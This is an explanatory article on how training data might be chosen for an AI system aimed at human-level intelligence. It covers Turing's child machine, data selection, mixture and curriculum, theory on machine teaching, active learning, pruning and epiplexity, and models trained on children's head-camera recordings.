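# Choosing training data for an AI system meant to reach human-level intelligence

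## What it means to choose the inputs of a learning system

Most current AI systems get their abilities from examples. Programmers write the procedure by which a system learns, but what it learns about grammar, chemistry or court procedure depends on the text, images and recordings it is trained on. Whoever picks the examples therefore determines much of what the system can do. The choice is fairly easy for a system with one task, since a program that reads handwritten postcodes needs pictures of handwritten digits. The right examples are not obvious for a system meant to match human intelligence in all areas, a goal researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). People learn from speech, sight, play, school and one another, and nobody knows which of these a machine would need, or whether it could do as well with something else entirely.

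### Turing's pupil and Voss's flood of data

The question came up before learning machines existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he ended the essay by asking how anyone might build one that could. Programming an adult mind by hand looked slow to him. He estimated that sixty people, each working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing.

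Turing traced the adult mind to three components: its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He proposed programming only the newborn state and leaving the rest to teaching. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again.

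Turing also discussed what a child machine should be taught. Rewards and punishments could only be part of the teaching, because a pupil who gets nothing else from the teacher cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows. The machine therefore needed another channel, such as a language for receiving instructions. It could probably do without legs and perhaps without eyes, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Turing was unsure whether to start with an abstract activity like chess or to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and then teach it English, and he thought people should try both. He had little evidence for these views, having taught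 one child machine a few things by a method he considered too unorthodox to call a success.

In Turing's scheme, a teacher picks the lessons. Peter Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, argued that the learner must do much of the picking itself. The world contains far more detail than any system can process or any task requires, so a general intelligence needs to control where it gets its data, in how much detail and in what format. Without that control, irrelevant data overwhelm the system, or it misses something crucial. AI developers usually avoided this problem by selecting and formatting the data beforehand, but Voss objected that this step relies on the person's intelligence rather than the software's.

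In one of Voss's planned tests, a program monitors the cameras and alarm panels of a factory. It learns what a normal day looks like through exposure alone, and scans everything at low resolution. When something looks off, it must learn to switch to high resolution to tell a minor disturbance from a serious one. Voss was describing a prototype still under development, and he reported no comparison with data that people had selected. He also granted that outside guidance speeds up learning. His argument is probably best read as a claim about what a generally intelligent system must be able to do, which leaves open whether a person or a machine would assemble the better training set for it.

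### How a present-day model learns from data

A neural network is the closest modern thing to Turing's notebook. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes it as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

In a language model the process runs like this. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The text itself holds the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. If the model gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the penalty is

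$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

If a model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at 1 it is zero. A model's loss on some data is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. After each batch of text, an algorithm works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss on that batch, and makes the change. The standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), calls this stage pretraining, and it is where the model picks up most of its knowledge of language and the world.

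A source that supplies 60 percent of the training tokens also supplies 60 percent of the corrections made to the model. The loss does not measure whether text is worth learning. Better predictions of spam lower the loss on a spam-filled batch, just as better predictions of physics lower it on a physics textbook.

A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't in itself make it useful. Post-training consists of later, smaller stages that teach the model to follow instructions, solve tasks or behave in a chosen way. Developers may train it on further examples chosen for the purpose (supervised fine-tuning), or let it produce answers and reward the good ones (reinforcement learning). The reward comes from people's preferences or from an automatic check of a mathematical result or a piece of code. Turing's worry about rewards applies here fairly directly, because a reward can be a single number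 for a whole answer, while prediction gives a correction at every token.

The stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts the training tokens for Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI: 5.93 trillion in pretraining, 150 billion in a more selective continuation that the developers call midtraining and long-context training, and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training accounts for less than 1 percent of the tokens, though token counts are a poor guide to how much each stage changes the model's behaviour.

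### Three decisions

Choosing training data for such a model involves at least three decisions: what to include, in what proportions, and in what order. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), puts all three into one scheme. At each step of training, every document in the pool of candidates has some probability of being drawn. A data strategy is a rule that sets these probabilities, and the best rule is the one that leaves the final model with the lowest loss on a stated target, within a fixed token budget.

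A toy pool of two encyclopedia articles and two forum posts is enough to tell the decisions apart:

| Decision | Article A | Article B | Post C | Post D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered pool) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Selection: drop post D | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixture: 80% encyclopedia | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Order, first half of training | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Order, second half of training | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

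Selection and mixture cannot replace each other. A weight on the whole forum cannot remove one bad post, and a filter that only keeps or drops documents cannot favour the encyclopedia four to one while keeping everything. In the ordered run, each document gets a quarter of the draws over the two halves together, as in the unfiltered pool, so any difference in the finished model would have to come from the order. Researchers call a deliberate order a curriculum. Xu and colleagues point out that many recent curricula follow some rule other than the easy-to-hard order the word suggests.

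Real projects combine these decisions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a midtraining stage for which the developers drew 100 billion tokens from a pool of about 2 trillion. One set of synthetic mathematics text (text that a model wrote or rewrote) comes to 5.62 billion tokens, under 0.3 percent of the pool. The developers used all of it, which made it 5.6 percent of the final mix, about twenty times its share of the pool. They also chose the order of training by placing the whole stage after the main pretraining run.

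### Who or what decides

No person can read trillions of tokens. According to GenLaw, a research group on generative AI and law, dataset creators usually pick whole sources first and then use automatic filters to remove unwanted documents. The possible ways of making these choices can be roughly ranked by how much they rely on human judgment.

- A person can include or exclude a source outright. The creators of the Pile, a public text dataset of 2020, chose to put in medical papers, legal documents and computer code.
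- A fixed rule can test each document for something countable. One widely used rule drops web pages outside the range of 50 to 100,000 words. Rules are cheap and easy to inspect, and blind to anything below the surface.
- A learned classifier, trained for instance to tell curated text from ordinary web text, can score each document. It picks up more than a word count does, but style can sway it: Xu and colleagues cite a test in which rewording documents in the manner of Wikipedia reversed one classifier's verdict on about 7 percent of them.
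- The model in training can supply the signal itself. One method estimates, at every step, which batch would most reduce the model's loss on a separate validation set, and trains on that batch. The extra estimates cost computing time, so some researchers take them from a small, cheap proxy model.

Self-selection is any arrangement in which a trained model decides what it or its successor learns from. It covers the last of these and overlaps with the classifier, since a developer may have last year's model grade the documents for this year's. People make decisions at every point on the scale. They set the word limits, picked the curated text from which the classifier learned, and chose the validation set. Points on the scale differ in how far those decisions are removed from the individual document. Voss would presumably say that even the last arrangement leaves much of the intelligence with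 the person.

Everyone who chooses training data also needs some idea of what good data are. GenLaw observes that people who ask for "clean" data want data that produce a good model, and that "good" is badly under-specified for a system with many uses. A model that never saw abusive language in training may produce none, but it may also do a poor job of summarising an abusive article for a user. Xu and colleagues likewise define an example as high quality if spending budget on it improves the target objective, given the model's current state. The same page of arithmetic could therefore be valuable early in training and worthless later. Data quality has no meaning without a target, so it matters a great deal what "human-level" means.

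### Doing what people do, or learning as people learn

"Human-level" can be taken to mean that a system can do what people can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on held-out tasks for each faculty and comparing its scores with the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The framework evaluates what a system accomplishes and deliberately leaves aside how, so it allows training on a thousand times more text than any person could read.

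The other reading concerns how people acquire skills. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. François Chollet, who designs the foundation's tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency of acquiring skills relative to what the system starts with, how much experience it gets and how hard the generalisation is. All else equal, a system that needs more experience to acquire the same skills is less intelligent by this definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a developer therefore cannot easily satisfy such a definition by adding more training data.

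The foundation's puzzles show how the two readings can require different data. In ARC-AGI-1, its first test, a person looks at a handful of paired grids of coloured cells, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid, in about 30 seconds on average. A developer who wants a model to solve these puzzles can have a model generate and solve new ones, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process until there are millions of puzzles. This is excellent data if the aim is to do what people do, and there would be no good reason to leave it out. But it defeats the aim of learning as people learn, because the model no longer has to work out anything unfamiliar from a few examples.

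The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have been trained, by design or by accident, on puzzles like those in its test. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as bare numbers, reasoned with the test's code for colours, which the prompt had never mentioned. This is good evidence that such puzzles were in the training data, but we can't tell from it how much of the model's score depended on them.

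Each reading has its critics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that no system with finite resources can perform well at everything, and that speed of adaptation is at least clearly measurable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tests of learning efficiency end up measuring skill at one class of puzzle. The readings also overlap. Burnell and colleagues include learning among their ten faculties, and *ARC-AGI-3* counts only the moves a system makes after it first encounters a new environment, leaving out the trillions of tokens it was trained on before. Anyone who compares a model with a child has to decide whether to count those tokens, or in Turing's terms, whether pretraining is part of the education or part of the state at birth.

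### What kinds of evidence bear on the choice

Training several human-level systems on different data and comparing them would test the effect of the data directly. But developing one leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so researchers have to study the effect indirectly.

Researchers can prove mathematically which examples help a learner most, but the proof applies to a real system only as far as its assumptions about the learner and the data hold. They can also measure the input that children receive, since children are known to reach human intelligence. Such studies can establish that a certain amount and kind of experience is enough for a child, who also relies on an inherited brain. Researchers can test whether the same input is enough for a network by training models on it.

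The best evidence about cause and effect comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers train the same model with the same budget and change only the selection, mixture or order of the data. Most of these experiments use small models, and according to Xu and colleagues, there is limited evidence that the results carry over to other sizes. Scaling studies address this weakness by repeating the comparison at several sizes and fitting a curve, which helps as long as the curve holds beyond the largest model in the study. When a model chooses or makes its own data, the natural comparison is with random draws or a human-designed filter, but the comparison is fair only if the computing used to choose the data counts towards the budget. Researchers can trace a particular ability or flaw to specific content by removing or inserting that content, but this is a slow way to evaluate all the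 data choices together.

Reports from developers are the only evidence from systems at full scale. They can show that a training recipe was good enough to produce a given system, but rarely which part of it mattered, because developers change many things at once and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, disclosure about training data is limited and inconsistent.

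## What theory says about which examples are worth learning from

Suppose a program has to locate a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Numbers below the cutoff are labeled 0, and numbers at or above it are labeled 1. The cutoff is 0.62, but the program isn't given this value. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) uses this kind of problem to compare three ways of getting examples.

In passive learning, the program receives randomly chosen numbers with their labels. The cutoff must lie between the highest number labelled 0 and the lowest number labelled 1. Neighbouring numbers in a random sample of size *n* are about 1/*n* apart on average, so the program needs on the order of 1,000 examples to narrow this gap to 0.001. Nearly all of these examples add no information, because once the program has seen that 0.60 is labelled 0, it can infer the same label for 0.13 and every other lower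 number.

In active learning, the program chooses which numbers someone labels. If the label for 0.5 is 0, the cutoff must be higher, so the program requests the label for 0.75. If that label is 1, the cutoff is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the program tries 0.625. Each label halves the remaining range, so after ten labels the range is 1/1,024 wide. For an error of at most ε, the passive learner needs about 1/ε labels and the active learner needs about log₂(1/ε), which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes as an exponential speedup.

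In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the cutoff designs the training set. Two examples are enough: 0.6195 labeled 0 and 0.6205 labeled 1. Two are also enough for a precision of one millionth, where the active learner needs 20 and the passive learner about a million. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) defines the teaching dimension as the smallest number of training examples that teaches a target model to a given learner, so here it is two. Which examples work depends on the learner. A learner that always places the cutoff midway between the highest example labeled 0 and the lowest labeled 1 can learn just as well from 0.52 and 0.72, but the teacher can take advantage of this only if it knows how the learner works.

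The teacher has to know the answer. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) attributes the teacher's advantage over an active learner to this knowledge, since an active learner must still explore to find the decision boundary. The size of the advantage varies widely between problems. According to *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020), the VC dimension, a standard measure of how much random data a problem takes, can be arbitrarily far from the teaching dimension, which measures how many well-chosen examples it takes. Nobody can therefore infer how small an ideal training set would be from how much data present-day models need.

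### Why the savings shrink

The cutoff is an unusually easy problem for an active learner, because every answer shows which way to look next. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes a slightly harder problem as far more subtle to analyse. Suppose the label is 1 only inside a short interval and 0 on both sides of it. A 0 no longer shows whether the interval lies to the left or to the right, so halving doesn't help until the program happens to pick a point inside the interval. If the interval is 0.001 wide, that takes on the order of 1,000 tries, about as many as with random examples. A teacher could still show where the interval is with four examples, two at each end. Much of what a general system has to learn is presumably more like the interval than the cutoff, since a learner can't ask a good question about a subject it has never come across.

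Wrong labels also do more damage to a learner that chooses its questions, because halving permanently discards half of the range after each answer. If one label in ten is wrong, the chance that all ten answers are right is only about 35 percent. Asking each question seven times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to about 97 percent and takes 70 questions, which is still a small number. But in most real distinctions, people disagree mainly about the cases closest to the boundary. If the labels there are nearly random, the program needs more and more repetitions as it gets closer to the boundary.

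The program in *Activized Learning* starts with a supply of unlabelled numbers and reduces how many labels it needs. Given 1,024 numbers, it needs 11 labels to do as well as a passive learner with all 1,024. Pretraining text doesn't need separate labelling, so choosing text can save only computing time, and only if the choosing takes less of it than training on the discarded text would have.

### Hard examples or easy ones

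A developer who has collected a pool of examples can discard some before training, which researchers call data pruning. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out mathematically which ones to discard. Their learner is a perceptron, a rule that multiplies each of *N* input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign. A "teacher" perceptron labels *P* random inputs, and a "student" has to recover the teacher's weights. A second student, the probe, is trained briefly and used only to estimate each example's margin, which is roughly how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary between yes and no. The smaller the margin, the harder the example. The developer ranks the examples by margin, keeps some fraction of them and trains a new student on those.

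Whether to keep hard or easy examples depends on *P*/*N*, the number of examples per weight. The developer should keep the hard ones when this ratio is high and the easy ones when it is low. If the student is learning a single cutoff, the hard examples next to it are always the most useful. With hundreds of weights, the student first has to find out which way the boundary faces, and an easy example indicates this roughly but reliably. A hard example's label depends on a tiny component in the right direction, and the rest of the example is unrelated to the label, so a student with only a few hard examples fits the irrelevant part. In a large pool, the student has more than enough easy examples to find the rough direction, and only the hard ones refine it.

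Sorscher and colleagues asked whether pruning could reduce error with fewer examples than usual, since cutting an error rate from 3 to 2 percent may otherwise take ten times as many. In their theory, a model trained on random data has an error proportional to 1/*P*, where *P* is the number of training examples. If the developer keeps only the hardest examples, as a fixed share of the pool, the error drops steeply at first and then declines as slowly as it does with random data. If that share shrinks as the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept.

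They found the predicted switch between easy and hard examples in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They also saw signs of the faster decline on three image datasets, including the much larger ImageNet. Most of the ten difficulty measures they tried on ImageNet did poorly, and the best needed a lot of computing and a label for every image. They developed another measure that needs less computing and no labels, and it did almost as well as the best.

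The theory assumes that the labels are right. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, let both the source of the labels and the ranking of examples be imperfect. They simulated small and large pools with good and bad label sources. A small set of hard examples beat the full pool only when the pool was large and the labels were good. Their theorem favours easy examples when the pool is large, the labels are poor and the ranking is excellent.

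Dohmatob and colleagues used this to explain a puzzle about mathematical reasoning. In results they collected from other groups, a language model solved 53.3 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, after post-training on 59,000 examples, and 56.7 percent after training on 1,000 picked from those. But on the hardest AIME questions, the same base model did better with more data, scoring 28.4 percent with 1,000 examples, 52.1 with 10,000 and 64.9 with a million. They suggest that the base model was already strong on most of the problems and needed only refinement there, but was weak on the hardest and needed broad exposure for those. This explanation may well be right, but they fitted it to known results, and the training sets differed in source as well as size.

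Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, finds that the best pruning strategy for a linear learner can be to keep only the 2*N* hardest examples, where *N* is the number of input dimensions. This result assumes correct labels, a perfect ranking and far more examples than dimensions. For 40 dimensions and a pool of 40,000, it means keeping 80 examples, or 0.2 percent. The error then falls in proportion to 1/*P* as the pool size *P* grows, compared with 1/√*P* for training on everything. Part of this gain comes from correcting a weakness of the training method, because the slower rate is typical of squared error and similar penalties. A perfect ranking also requires a teacher who knows the true boundary, since it sorts examples by their distance from it. When examples are scarce, Dohmatob finds that pruning helps if the ranking is nearly perfect and a suitable share of the easy examples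 is kept. In his test with a noticeably worse ranking, keeping everything worked best.

Language data give the theory mixed support. *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (2023) reports that dropping the hardest examples usually hurt a text classifier more than dropping the easiest. With one measure of difficulty, removing 45 percent of the data, all of it easy, lowered the classifier's accuracy by only half a percentage point. In pretraining, though, *When Less is More* (2023) reports the most consistent results from keeping examples in the middle of the difficulty ranking. Its main measure of difficulty was perplexity, which is high for text that a model predicts badly. High perplexity alone doesn't distinguish a demanding proof from broken markup or random strings, which are probably common in the highest-perplexity web text and remain hard however long a model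 trains on them.

### Epiplexity: structure that a limited learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that separates the two. Imagine sending a dataset to someone in the shortest possible form. The sender first transmits a program that predicts the data, then whatever the program fails to predict. A longer program is worth its length only if it saves more in the second part. Finzi and colleagues add a limit *T* on the program's running time and look for the program with the shortest total:

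$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

Here *X* is the dataset, |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and *P*(*X*) is the probability the program assigns to the data. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program, |*P*\*|. The second term, evaluated for that program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable. The pattern 01 repeated for a million digits has little of either. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than one that assigns every outcome the same probability.

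Because of the time limit, the measure depends on the learner. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so a learner with unlimited time could identify it and predict every digit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no realistic learner can do this, and Finzi and colleagues prove that the generator's output then has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice researchers train a neural network and look at its loss curve. The simpler of two estimates adds up, over the whole run, the difference between the loss on each piece of data when the network first met it and the loss of the finished network on the same piece:

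$$\text{epiplexity} \approx \sum_i \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

*Z*ᵢ is the piece of data at step *i*, *P*ᵢ the network just before that step, and *P*_M the finished network. On a graph, this is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. Some invented losses for five batches show how it behaves:

| Data | Loss on successive batches | Area above the final loss |
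|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| One phrase, repeated | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Structured text | 8, 7, 5, 3, 2 | 6 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 15 |

Finzi and colleagues recommend this estimate for crude rankings and admit that it isn't rigorous. The argument behind it doesn't guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. The estimate is also typically several times larger than the one from a stricter method, which trains a student network on a teacher network's output and takes two to ten times as long. The two methods ranked datasets similarly in the tests, but Finzi and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

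### Three paradoxes about information

Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain three of the theory's results that seem to contradict experience.

In standard information theory, computation cannot create information. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from a short list of rules and ended up with megabytes of learned strategy. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 they learned the simple pattern almost at once, and under rule 30 they learned nothing. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity, the amount of structure a model with limited computing power can learn, was high.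 The three programs are about equally short, so running a short program can create something worth learning or just noise. This undercuts the claim that synthetic data can never add anything, although it doesn't show that any particular synthetic text is useful.

Another classical result is that the total information in two things is the same whichever one comes first. Finzi and colleagues formatted a large collection of chess games in two ways, putting the final board either after the moves or before them. Working out the board from the moves is routine, but reconstructing the moves from the board takes some understanding of the position. With enough compute, the models trained with the board first had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training, they solved chess puzzles about as well as the other models and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Choosing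 the format with the lower training loss would therefore have meant choosing the worse one. The experiment changed the order within each game, so its result doesn't directly apply to curricula, which change the order of whole documents.

The remaining paradox is that a model trained to predict data can learn more than the process that produced them contains, even though it does best by matching that process. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A novelist can decide who the murderer is and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the name at the end has to infer it from them. In one experiment, a short program generated sequences from a table of probabilities, and the model saw the table with some columns missing. It learned to use the visible columns and infer the missing ones from the sequence, which the generating program never had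 to do. This removes one reason for thinking that a model pretrained on human text can't exceed human ability, but it doesn't show that ordinary text forces a model to make inferences beyond those of its authors.

### Text against images

Finzi and colleagues also compared text from the web, chess games and small images, using models with up to 160 million parameters (adjustable weights). Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, even though the images held the most information in total. Over 99 percent of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of pixels. Text also ranked highest in an extrapolation to a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). This fits the common experience that pretraining on text helps with a wider range of tasks than pretraining on images.

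The low epiplexity of images is partly due to their format, so it doesn't show that a human-level system can do without sight. When Finzi and colleagues measured images in a coarser code, which leaves out much of the fine detail, the epiplexity rose considerably. Epiplexity also depends on the learner. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) found that the epiplexity of the same kind of synthetic problems first rose and then fell as the model solving them got larger.

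### Useful for what?

Finzi and colleagues stress that data with high epiplexity isn't necessarily useful for a given task, because a model may learn a great deal of structure that the task doesn't need. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested how closely epiplexity and usefulness are related. They trained one small model on each of five sources, such as Wikipedia and computer code, and found a correlation of 0.88 between a source's epiplexity and the model's average score on seven tasks. With only five points, a correlation that high could still occur with almost no real relationship. They also built a selector that favours sources with a high expected gain in epiplexity, an idea close to the curiosity measures in research on self-directed learning. It raised average accuracy on ten tasks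 from 42.2 to 43.3 percent in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Su and colleagues note that their selector maximises a stand-in for epiplexity and that they tested only small models.

Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, showed that a dataset with more learnable structure can be less useful for a later task. Dataset A had rich, regular patterns, but only 10 percent of its sequences contained the clue that the task required. Dataset B had weaker patterns, with the clue in 95 percent of its sequences. A score for learned structure ranked A higher in all three runs. The model trained on B did better on the task in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and the two models were nearly level in the third. Li's score rewards a low final loss, whereas epiplexity rewards a large area under the loss curve, so the experiment doesn't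 refute epiplexity. But any measure that ignores the task can rank the less useful dataset higher.

The other theories avoid this problem by assuming a target. Active learning starts with a known question, teaching starts with a known answer, and pruning ranks examples by their distance from one particular boundary. For a general system, choosing the target is most of the difficulty. Suppose a learner has to find many cutoffs, one per question, and each example comes with its label for every question. A teacher needs two examples per cutoff, so 500 cutoffs may take 1,000 examples, about as many as a random sample needs to find all 500. The random sample also helps with questions nobody has thought of yet, while a pair of examples on either side of 0.62 is nearly useless for finding a cutoff at 0.3.

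This argument for breadth is separate from the argument that a large enough model can absorb useless documents along with useful ones. It doesn't by itself favour an unfiltered pool, since a scrambled page may carry no usable label for any question. A developer who wants a system to do what people do can still list tasks and select data for them, though the list might miss some. If the aim is for the system to acquire unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person, no complete list can exist, and none of these theories gives a provably best rule for choosing data for tasks still unknown.

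## What children take in, and models trained on it

Children learn a language and a good deal of everyday physics from far less input than current models get, and nobody filters that input piece by piece. Researchers have estimated how much children take in, recorded parts of it with cameras worn on the children's heads, and trained neural networks on the recordings.

### How much a child hears and sees

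*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies indicating that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. That is about 27,000 words a day, though the amount must vary a lot between households. At an average of about 1.3 tokens per English word, 50 million words is about 65 million tokens.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, assume that a young child is awake for ten hours a day, which adds up to about 18,000 hours of visual experience by the fifth birthday. By comparison, Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 1.73 million hours of video, according to Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*.

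| Input | Child by age five | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 65 million tokens | Olmo 3, pretraining: 5.93 trillion tokens | about 90,000 |
| Video | 18,000 waking hours | V-JEPA 2: 1.73 million hours | about 95 |

The gap between what children take in and what models are trained on is nearly a thousand times larger for language than for video. Even if children need 100 million words, the upper limit researchers usually assume, the language ratio is about 45,000. The video ratio is larger when the comparison is with younger children. Infants reliably expect a hidden object to still exist before their first birthday, when they have been awake for at most 3,650 hours. V-JEPA 2 trained on over 470 times as many hours of video.

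These ratios compare learners with different abilities, since a five-year-old can't write software or discuss contract law. But counting adult reading closes only a little of the gap. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years, roughly one two-thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. People must therefore get more out of each word, bring more to it, or learn from something other than words. The difference matters most for a system meant to learn as people do.

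### Recordings from a child's head

The SAYCam dataset holds 472 hours of video from three children who wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. One child, called S, contributed the most, 194 hours. Assuming ten waking hours a day, that is about 2.5 percent of the time S was awake during those months.

BabyView is newer and larger. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, describe its 2025 version as 863 hours from 31 children, while Aw and colleagues count 868 hours and 34 children. The BabyView camera has better sound and a taller field of view than SAYCam's, and an accelerometer records its movement.

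Speech in these recordings seldom describes what the camera shows. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 BabyView children. They scored each utterance against the frames from the same moment using CLIP, an OpenAI model that estimates how well a text fits an image. On average, 12.64 percent of utterances fit well, though the share was near 8 percent in some families and near 16 in others. Many of the rest were remarks between adults or were about absent things, such as the cows a child would see on a trip to Ohio. The true share may be somewhat higher, because people matched some utterances and frames that CLIP scored low. It is still far below the share in a dataset of captioned pictures, where somebody wrote each text to describe its image.

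### Learning words from one child's video

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested whether a network could learn the meanings of words from such material. They used 61 hours of S's video and paired what people said to the child with frames from the same moment. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike for paired frames and utterances, and less alike for unpaired ones. The data had no labels showing which word went with which object. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, and rarely otherwise, training moves the numbers for the word and for the sight of a ball closer together.

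The test gave the model a word and four frames, one of which showed what the word named. Across 22 common categories, the model picked the right frame 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, trained on a web-scale set of captioned images, scored only 66.7 percent on the same test.

*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children, because results from one child might depend on that child's home. Transcribing the speech with software yielded seven times as much usable material as the earlier hand transcripts. Vong and Lake trained separate models on each child's recordings and tested them on 41 categories, using new frames from the same child. The best models scored 51 percent for S, 49 for Y and 43 for A, again with chance at 25. Some of S's test frames came from videos that were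 also in the training set. Vong and Lake suspect that A's score was lower because A's parents often talked to each other about things out of view.

More recordings of the same child added little. Using all of S's transcribed speech, about three and a half times the original amount, raised accuracy on the 22 categories from 56.9 to 63.2 percent. The extra video showed much the same rooms and toys, but CLIP's score suggests that the test may also leave little room for improvement.

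The experiments show that a fairly generic network can learn common nouns from a small part of a child's input, without built-in assumptions about how words work. Lin and colleagues used a broader test, and their models did much worse. They trained two kinds of model on BabyView and on other datasets of roughly the same size. The test covered grammar and both common and rare words, using realistic and cartoon pictures instead of frames from the child's home. Each question had two possible answers, and the models trained on BabyView scored 50.5 and 53.6 percent, hardly better than guessing. The same designs scored 61.9 and 66.5 percent after training on curated picture captions.

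To find out whether the mismatch between words and pictures was to blame, Lin and colleagues moved captions at random to the wrong pictures:

| Captions moved to a wrong picture | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 64.6% | 55.3% |
| 75% | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| 100% | 48.8% | 49.4% |

The contrastive model learns to match texts with images, as Vong's did, and the generative model learns to write the caption. When three quarters of the captions were mismatched, the contrastive model lost only about five points, while the generative model lost nearly everything it had learned. How strictly a developer needs to filter out mismatched pairs seems to depend heavily on the training objective. Children cope with the material in BabyView, even though it is closer to the bottom of the table than to the middle by Lin and colleagues'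 measure of fit, and its utterances average five words against ten for the captions.

### Two results on intuitive physics

Su, LeGris and colleagues trained V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, on the SAYCam videos. V-JEPA learns by predicting an abstract summary of each hidden part of a video rather than its pixels. They tested it on IntPhys2, a set of paired videos in which one shows a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing while out of sight. They measured how far each video departed from the model's predictions and counted the model as right if the impossible video departed further. It was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while people score 96.44 percent.

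Models trained on child video did poorly, and those trained on internet video did hardly any better. V-JEPA 2, trained on 1.73 million hours, scored 0.52, and a model trained on 128 hours of instructional videos scored 0.54. A different kind of model trained on SAYCam scored 0.53. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer one source over another, and it suggests that adding more video from either source will not by itself teach these models what the test measures.

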